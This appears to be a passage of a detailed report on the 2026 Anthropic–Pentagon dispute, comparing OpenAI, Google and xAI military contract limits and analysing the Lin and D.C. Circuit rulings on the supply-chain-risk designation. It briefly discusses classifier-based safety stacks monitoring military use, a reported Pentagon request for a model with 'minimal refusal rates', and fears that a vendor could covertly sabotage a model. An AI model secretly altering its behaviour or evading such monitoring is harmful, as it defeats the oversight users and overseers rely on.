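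OpenAI's safety stack is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war, although Anthropic could not do this to a deployed model. OpenAI says the Pentagon agreed to let it keep "full discretion" over a safety stack that OpenAI updates while the military uses the model. Tech Policy Press asked how the same restrictions, "reinforced by even stronger tools for enforcement", had suddenly become acceptable.

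One possible answer is that the restrictions differed, since OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied its weapons clause to Pentagon policy. Another is that relations with Anthropic had become too hostile for a deal. A Pentagon official told Axios that Anthropic had refused "reasonable discussion" because of "personal vendettas". The March 2 amendment supports the second explanation, at least for surveillance, because it shows that the Pentagon would accept from a supplier it preferred a written limit on commercial data.

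### Who decides whether the Pentagon has broken the terms?

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. It has not published a clause on who decides whether there has been a violation, though one may exist. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They include a contract amendment with OpenAI, dated February 27, in which the government blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight".

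Another part of the amendment lets the Pentagon send OpenAI's engineers to support combat commands. These engineers could notice misuse that a classifier misses, but they would also help the military use the model more effectively. Their presence does not show that OpenAI can stop a use it objects to.

The Intercept also received a document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI had signed a separate paper on February 6 that appears to accept the version of the contract containing those words. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the first document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

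OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI may still be right, since officials could have released the wrong file, but the signed version that would settle the question is not public. The wording would not by itself disprove OpenAI's account of its safety stack, because even a model that rarely refused could have strict classifiers around it.

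### Amodei's memo and OpenAI's answer

Amodei criticized these protections in a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's more than 2,000 employees, apparently written within hours of OpenAI's announcement. The memo soon leaked to The Information, a technology news site. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he called OpenAI's approach "80% safety theater", a term for measures that look protective but protect very little.

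According to TechRadar, Amodei doubted that OpenAI's "safety layer" would work as advertised. He objected to the phrase "all lawful use" because the law on domestic surveillance leaves so much open. He thought OpenAI cared more about "placating employees" than preventing misuse, and called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He also accused the Trump administration of punishing Anthropic for its lack of political loyalty.

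Fortune (2026) reported that the memo annoyed several people who had sympathized with Anthropic. Critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. On March 5, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone.

His technical criticism was partly right, because classifiers can miss requests that look harmless, but Anthropic's own technical protections for these two uses were even weaker. His criticism of the surveillance terms was weaker three days after he wrote it, once OpenAI had added the clause on commercial data.

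OpenAI published its answer to Anthropic's public arguments on February 28. It wrote that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly described how Anthropic enforced the two limits, though Claude Gov kept some of its safety training. OpenAI also said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

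In September OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement bars the use of the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published clause bars this only where a law or policy requires human control, a condition Evans left out. Either the signed contract is stricter than the published excerpt, or Evans simplified the terms.

### The brief from OpenAI and Google employees

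On March 9, the day Anthropic sued, 37 engineers, scientists and researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Google, including Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, asked the court to let them file a brief supporting Anthropic (MLex, *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation*, 2026). One of them was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

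The signers called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power" and said it would harm public debate about AI. They also defended the two limits. In a passage quoted by Newswav, they wrote that even the best current AI "cannot safely or reliably handle" choosing whom to kill without a human involved, and that mass surveillance of Americans should be off limits to it.

The first claim is a technical judgment within the signers' expertise, and their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. It is useful support for Amodei's argument about reliability, though the 37 signers are a tiny share of the two companies' staff. The second claim is about what governments should be allowed to do, and the signers' knowledge of how to build language models gives them no special authority on that question.

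### xAI and Google

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed before the others. By February 23 it had agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems for all lawful uses, a defense official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not respond to Axios's questions. The deal gave the Pentagon a possible replacement for Claude the day before Hegseth met Amodei, although officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

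Google followed in late April with a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The day before the company confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees signed a letter opposing such an agreement, according to The Next Web. In 2018, a similar employee protest led Google to drop its work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage. This time the leadership went ahead despite the opposition, Fortune (2026) reported.

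Under Google's contract, as quoted by The Next Web, the system is "not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon "should not" use it for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". The wording on weapons explicitly includes choosing targets, which Anthropic's limit does not mention.

The wording is weak in other ways. In a contract, "should not" often expresses advice, while "shall not" would impose a duty. The final phrase seems to apply to both surveillance and weapons, so an official could argue that the Pentagon may profile a whole city if someone supervises the work appropriately. The quoted wording does not define "appropriate". It also does not refer to any particular law, so a change in the law would not directly alter it, but the Pentagon could change its own view of what is appropriate.

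Google also appears to have little power to enforce the clause. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a source who said the contract gives the company no veto over how the government uses its technology. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full control of its own safety settings and filters. These details about Google come from press reports because the full contract is classified.

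The table compares what is public. Its answers about future changes in the law are inferences, except for OpenAI's own claim.

| | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI | Google, as reported | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Banned | Banned only where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight | No public limit |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Banned | Bans intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight | No public limit |
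| If law or policy changes | Limits stay the same | OpenAI says today's standards stay; the published text is unclear | Wording stays, but "appropriate" is open to interpretation | Permitted uses change with the law |
| Means of detecting a violation | None for a deployed model | Classifiers and cleared staff, according to OpenAI | Not public | Not public |

### The May 1 agreements and the secret contracts

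On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and Musk's SpaceX, which by then included xAI. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as covering "lawful use".

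Warren wrote to Hegseth on July 6 that the Pentagon had revealed almost nothing else about the terms. She requested the contracts and asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same language. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms than it offered Anthropic in February, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since then. She noted, citing The New York Times, that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

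The Pentagon also kept adding models to its other systems. On August 31 it announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform where the dispute with Anthropic began (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Two researchers left Google DeepMind in October over its military work, and the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in November that Zier, a Pentagon veteran, had taken over responsibility for OpenAI's limits on military use.

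None of these companies' classified-network contracts is public in full. OpenAI has published excerpts of its contract, and the government has released a redacted version. Google's terms are known only from press reports. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the Google and xAI contracts. The older Google and xAI documents it did receive have no section on oversight, but they cover prototypes the companies agreed to build in 2025, so the newer contracts may differ.

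Anthropic's side of the comparison is also incomplete. Early in the dispute, thezvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that outsiders could not tell how much of Claude's protection was contractual. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the contracts clause by clause to check OpenAI's claim that it has more guardrails than Anthropic. They also cannot tell whether the Pentagon agreed to an outright ban on fully autonomous weapons with any supplier. That is the limit for which OpenAI's published terms offer the weakest substitute.

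## How did the courts judge the two limits?

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that insisting on a contract term did not make the company a supply chain risk under Section 3252. In September two of the three judges in Washington ruled that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, that the exclusion was legal, and that the broader wording of Section 4713 covered the case. The difference between the two laws explains most of the disagreement about supply chain risk. The judges disagreed about speech because they drew opposite conclusions from many of the same events about why Hegseth acted.

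### The rulings of March and April

Lin opened her March 26 injunction, reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, by writing that the case "touches on an important public debate". At that stage she had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. She thought it was, because the evidence suggested that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

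Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on April 8 the Washington judges refused to suspend the other designation, although they expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime. Their order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for Hegseth's determination. The majority gave the same explanation in September.

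The judges differed at the May 19 hearing. Henderson said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part, according to Law&Crime. Katsas and Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, Bloomberg Government reported.

When Lin issued her final ruling in August, Anthropic told the Washington court that the ruling should carry weight there, and the government urged the judges to disregard it, according to *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* (Miller, 2026). As quoted by Bot Mutiny, the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252 but was applying a different law.

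### Speech or a contract term?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech, but it doesn't require the government to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. On February 26 Amodei refused the Pentagon's term and publicly explained why he thought it was dangerous, so each court had to decide whether the refusal or the criticism had led to the designation.

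Lin applied a three-part test in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If Anthropic showed all this, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

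The government argued that a contract dispute involved no speech. Lin disagreed, citing a 2018 Supreme Court decision that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. She wrote that Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, not just the terms of one contract. The government did not dispute the second part of the test.

For the third part, Lin relied on the February 27 posts, Michael's memorandum and the timing. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and he and Trump had both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been courteous and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She also thought Hegseth had little reason to announce the designation on social media, before any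 formal process had begun, except to make an example of the company.

Her reading of "strong-arm" is debatable. Trump may have meant the refusal, since his sentence goes on to accuse Anthropic of forcing the Pentagon to "obey their Terms of Service". The memorandum is better evidence because Michael had to give the Pentagon's official reasons in it.

He wrote that the risk from Anthropic "escalated from a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat during the talks. He gave several reasons, including the company's terms and the approval role he said it wanted in operations. But he also wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, was using the talks for its "own public relations" and was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin called these passages direct evidence that Anthropic's speech was a substantial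 motive.

The government told Lin it had simply lost trust in Anthropic. A buyer may sometimes judge what a supplier will do by what the supplier says. If Amodei had threatened in an interview to sabotage Claude, nobody would expect the Pentagon to ignore him. But he had said the military makes military decisions and had offered a smooth handover, which gave the Pentagon little reason to expect sabotage. Lin found that the government had no "articulable basis" for fearing it.

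The government also cited Amodei's leaked memo, in which he accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying. Lin pointed out that the article publishing the memo was dated March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. Nothing suggested that Hegseth knew of the memo when he signed.

Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, used a similar test but found that Anthropic failed its last part. He agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two". Eugene Volokh, a law professor, reprinted this reasoning in Reason.

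He based this on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. On February 24, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by February 27, and he acted only after the company refused.

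Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness" of executive action. He wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" and thought the post was mostly about Anthropic's terms, since Hegseth had called the company's behavior a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

Part of the evidence on timing supports neither side. Katsas argued that speech could not have been the cause because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, and Lin argued that the contract terms could not have been because it had tolerated the two limits for two years. The timing weakens both arguments, because the Pentagon began demanding a new term at about the same time that the quarrel became public.

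The February 24 meeting is the best evidence for Katsas's view. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the term. Lin replied that newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and that no official had mentioned a supply chain risk before the coverage began. Still, nothing in the accounts of the meeting suggests that Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic if it stopped talking to reporters.

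The memorandum is the best evidence for Lin's view, and Katsas did not discuss the complaints in it about the press in the passage that Reason reprinted. If Michael thought the dispute was "potentially manageable" until Anthropic took it public, the publicity made a difference by his own account. The designation almost certainly would not have happened without the refusal, but it might not have happened without the publicity either.

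The result may depend on which side has the burden of proof. Lin required the government to prove that it would have designated a company that refused without speaking publicly. The government said it would have, but could point to little evidence. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, and he thought the refusal alone was enough to explain it.

One of Lin's arguments on this point is weak. The government had written that it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing. But the Pentagon might have had the same fear and still not punished a supplier that cooperated. The government pointed out that it acted only after Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions.

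The courts were also reviewing different measures. The Washington judges considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company. A worry about sabotaged military software cannot explain why a contractor that makes uniforms should stop using Claude for its accounts, so it is easier to infer that the broader measures were meant to punish Anthropic.

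Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or buyer than when it regulates everyone. Lin held that the posts went well beyond a buyer's decisions, and that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient standard. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

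The difference in scope only partly explains why the courts ruled differently. Lin also struck down the Section 3252 designation, which was nearly as narrow as the one upheld in Washington. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and the Pentagon relied mainly on the same memorandum for each.

### Can an open limit be a supply chain risk?

On this issue the two courts could both be right, because Congress used different words in the two laws.

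| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology that an agency buys |
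| With what effect | To spy on the system, or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it | To spy on the product, or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use the law | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency |

In his memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic met the Section 3252 definition because its "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it a veto over operations. Lin answered that Congress had written the law for "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow.

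Lin supported this with the law's history. A Senate committee said in 2010 that it worried about suppliers introducing "counterfeit or malicious code". In 2012 the Pentagon wrote in its instructions that the danger came from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Otherwise, the secretary could use the label on any company he found difficult.

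The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might turn to secret sabotage if it did not get its way. Such sabotage would fit the definition, but Lin saw no evidence for it beyond the company's openly stated terms and one executive's question to a contractor.

In Washington, the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary, because Section 4713 applies to "any person". The parties there disputed the word "manipulate", which Anthropic said must involve ill intent because Congress had listed it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The majority disagreed and, according to CCIA, defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow".

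Under those definitions, Anthropic's case was hard to win. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how Claude works in a way that disallows some functions. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's openness about its restrictions did not matter either, because the majority found nothing in the law that required the conduct to be secret.

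The wording partly supports the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the four verbs, and it would not have needed the word if all four already implied malice. In 2018 it could also have copied "adversary" and "subvert" from the earlier law, but it chose broader terms.

The majority's definition is broad, though. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon translation software that stops working when the license expires. The company controls the product so as to deny a function, which seems to meet the definition even though the contract states the expiry date. Almost every software maker similarly decides what its product will and will not do.

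Other parts of Section 4713 would have to protect such a company. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* allows an exclusion only if senior officials recommend it because the risk is "significant" and the agency head finds it necessary for national security. Those requirements would probably protect the translation company, but they depend largely on the judgment of the agency that wants to exclude the supplier.

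### Judge Henderson's dissent

In a passage quoted by CCIA, Henderson argued that because "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it refers to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the law's history supported this reading because Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". She accused the majority of relying on a "sterilized definition" that made any supplier with enforceable restrictions look like a threat.

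She therefore concluded that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse's case summary appears to be mistaken in stating that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition. Bot Mutiny quotes a passage in which she concluded that Congress did not intend the law to cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of terms that the government dislikes. She would also have had no obvious reason to dissent if she thought Anthropic met the definition.

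Henderson also worried about whichever supplier replaced Anthropic. It would face a choice, she wrote: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic had tried to decline the Pentagon's terms and was designated anyway, which weakens any reply the Pentagon could make that a company may always decline to sell to it.

Henderson's dissent does not address whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech. As Volokh noted in Reason, she did not need to, because she had already found that the law did not authorize the exclusion. Only three judges ruled on the speech claim. Lin accepted it, and Katsas and Rao rejected it.

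The drawback of her interpretation is that an honest supplier's restriction can stop a weapon from working just as surely as sabotage can, and the supplier's motives make no difference to the soldiers who depend on it. But the Pentagon can deal with an open restriction by reading the contract and buying something else. It needs special powers mainly against dangers that a supplier conceals, which is a good reason to think that Congress had those dangers in mind.

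### Notice to the company

Anthropic first learned of its designation from Hegseth's post, and it did not see the memorandum behind it until after it had sued.

Lin held that this violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The government must normally let a company respond before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right. She cited a 1971 case about a law that let officials publicly post the names of heavy drinkers and forbid shops to sell them liquor. The government had likewise damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work.

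In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group moves it. Lin found no such emergency here. The Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version of Claude, so its concern about future versions was not urgent. She also thought a hearing would have been useful, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's belief that the company could interfere with a deployed model.

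Section 4713 let Hegseth postpone notice only in an urgent case, and Anthropic argued that its case was not urgent. The majority held that any mistake in delaying notice was harmless, according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon sent Anthropic a fuller notice with supporting documents on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his decision. Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", so an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The majority also rejected the due process claim, reasoning that the Pentagon's need for speed justified hearing from the company afterwards.

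*Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed a second petition against the June decision as a precaution and asked the court to combine the two cases. The September ruling covered both.

Whether the error was harmless depends on how open Hegseth was to changing his mind in June. He had ended his February post with "This decision is final", and by June he was defending the decision in two courts. He was probably less willing to listen by then than he would have been before committing himself in public.

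The ruling is also in some tension with the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 decision that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese company, before labeling it a "Chinese military company". Lin quoted that decision when she wrote that she "cannot presume" an earlier response from Anthropic would have had no effect. The majority in Anthropic's case could answer that it did not have to presume anything, since Hegseth had by then considered Anthropic's response and rejected it.

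### Less intrusive measures

Both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. For example, the Pentagon could have kept the tested version of Claude and refused new ones, limited Claude to work unrelated to weapons, or told its main contractors to replace it by a certain date.

Lin found that Hegseth had repeated the words of the requirement without meeting it. The Pentagon's records described no alternatives. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell committees of Congress which alternatives he considered and why he rejected them, but his six identical letters included neither.

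Lin found another procedural error. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganization, though the Pentagon had not changed the rule. He was also the official negotiating with Anthropic, so he was assessing the danger of leaving the company alone while trying to get it to accept a term.

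The Washington majority accepted much less. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, it wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of studying every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. That is a sensible reason to reject a use-by-use review, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not have made an equally clean break through its ordinary purchasing powers, as Amodei had offered to help it do.

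### Deference and the talks about Mythos

Judges usually defer to the government on national security because officials know more about threats and answer to voters. The Washington majority thought Hegseth's decision called for "more deference" for this reason, according to CCIA. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, the majority concluded that he had stayed within the law because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

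Lin agreed that the government was "certainly owed deference". But she held that even the greatest deference could not justify upholding a decision made without evidence that sabotage was likely, and she doubted that sabotage was the Pentagon's real concern. A court has little reason to defer to experts' judgment if it believes they were justifying a decision already made.

The dates supported her belief. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday. The only earlier document offered in support was a vendor's report of February 26, written after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the supposed risks. The government cited a Supreme Court case that allowed an official to favor a result from the start, but Lin noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

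She also compared the Pentagon's stated fear with the government's behavior. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael had written that a deal was "very close" the day after the designation. On April 7, Anthropic announced its Mythos model for use in cyber defense.

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before releasing it and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" discussions about working together. According to news reports Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it believed might poison its software.

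This evidence is useful but less direct than the memorandum. The talks took place weeks after the designation and mostly involved officials other than Hegseth, so they are weak evidence of what he believed on March 3. The government might also want to use Mythos to find weaknesses in its software while thinking Anthropic too risky for weapons. But software that protects critical systems is a tempting target for a saboteur, and the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon. Officials who truly feared Anthropic would presumably have explained what precautions they were taking.

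| Issue | Lin, August 27 | Katsas and Rao, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the designation | Public criticism was a substantial motive | Refusal of a contract term |
| Open usage limits | Not a supply chain risk under Section 3252 | Can contribute to one under Section 4713 |
| Notice | The government had to hear from Anthropic first | Hearing from it afterwards was enough |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that Hegseth considered any | He could reasonably choose a clean break |
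| Deference | Owed, but the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext | The risk was Hegseth's to judge |

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the case raises "questions of exceptional importance" and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic said in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth wrongly skipped the advance notice that Congress required.

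The argument about unchecked power is the stronger of the two because it extends to companies outside AI. Any agency head can use Section 4713, so the Treasury could in principle apply the majority's reading to a maker of accounting software.

Kevin Frazier sides with Anthropic on what the law means, arguing in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. Such statements can help clarify an ambiguous word, but many judges give them little weight if they think the text is clear.

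Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They and other supporters argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. The first claim might show that the case is important, but neither helps a judge decide what "manipulate" means.

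The first argument against a rehearing is that if "any person" and "manipulate" are broad, Congress wrote them that way, and companies that dislike the result can ask Congress to change the law. The ruling also conflicts less with Lin's than Anthropic suggests, at least on the definition, because the majority accepted her reading of the narrower law. The two rulings do conflict over speech, but that dispute is about what caused one decision, and full courts prefer to settle legal questions that will come up again.

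The America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier's control over critical technology is a risk in itself, which would also support letting the ruling stand. The argument persuasively supports avoiding such suppliers, but less persuasively supports the Pentagon labeling them security threats.

The government has not yet had to answer the petition, because the winning side responds only if the court asks. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation. If the full court denies the petition, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

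### What the rulings leave in force

Lin canceled the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in law. She also granted an injunction against carrying out Trump's order to stop using the company's products, and refused to delay the injunction for a week.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had also broken a law against unauthorized sanctions. But she rejected that claim against several other agencies, such as NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the records did not show that they had made a final decision.

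The September ruling leaves in place the Section 4713 exclusion, which Lin had no power to review. The table's answers for some ordinary cases are inferences from the two rulings.

| Case | Allowed under the two rulings? |
|---|---|
| The Treasury chooses to buy Claude | Yes |
| A defense contractor uses Claude for its own payroll | Yes |
| A contractor builds Claude into a Pentagon data platform | No, because the exclusion covers subcontracts |
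| The Pentagon buys Claude directly | No |
| The Pentagon picks a competitor because it dislikes the two limits | Yes, with or without a designation |

Either result could change. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reported that both cases could take years. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, two appeals courts would have interpreted the same events in opposite ways, giving the Supreme Court more reason to hear the dispute.

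Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put the two limits into a Pentagon contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and Henderson objected to the security label, not to the Pentagon buying from someone else. The majority decided that Hegseth was entitled to treat Anthropic as a risk he did not have to accept, because the company insisted on the limits and could build its restrictions into later versions of Claude. It did not hold that the limits themselves were dangerous.
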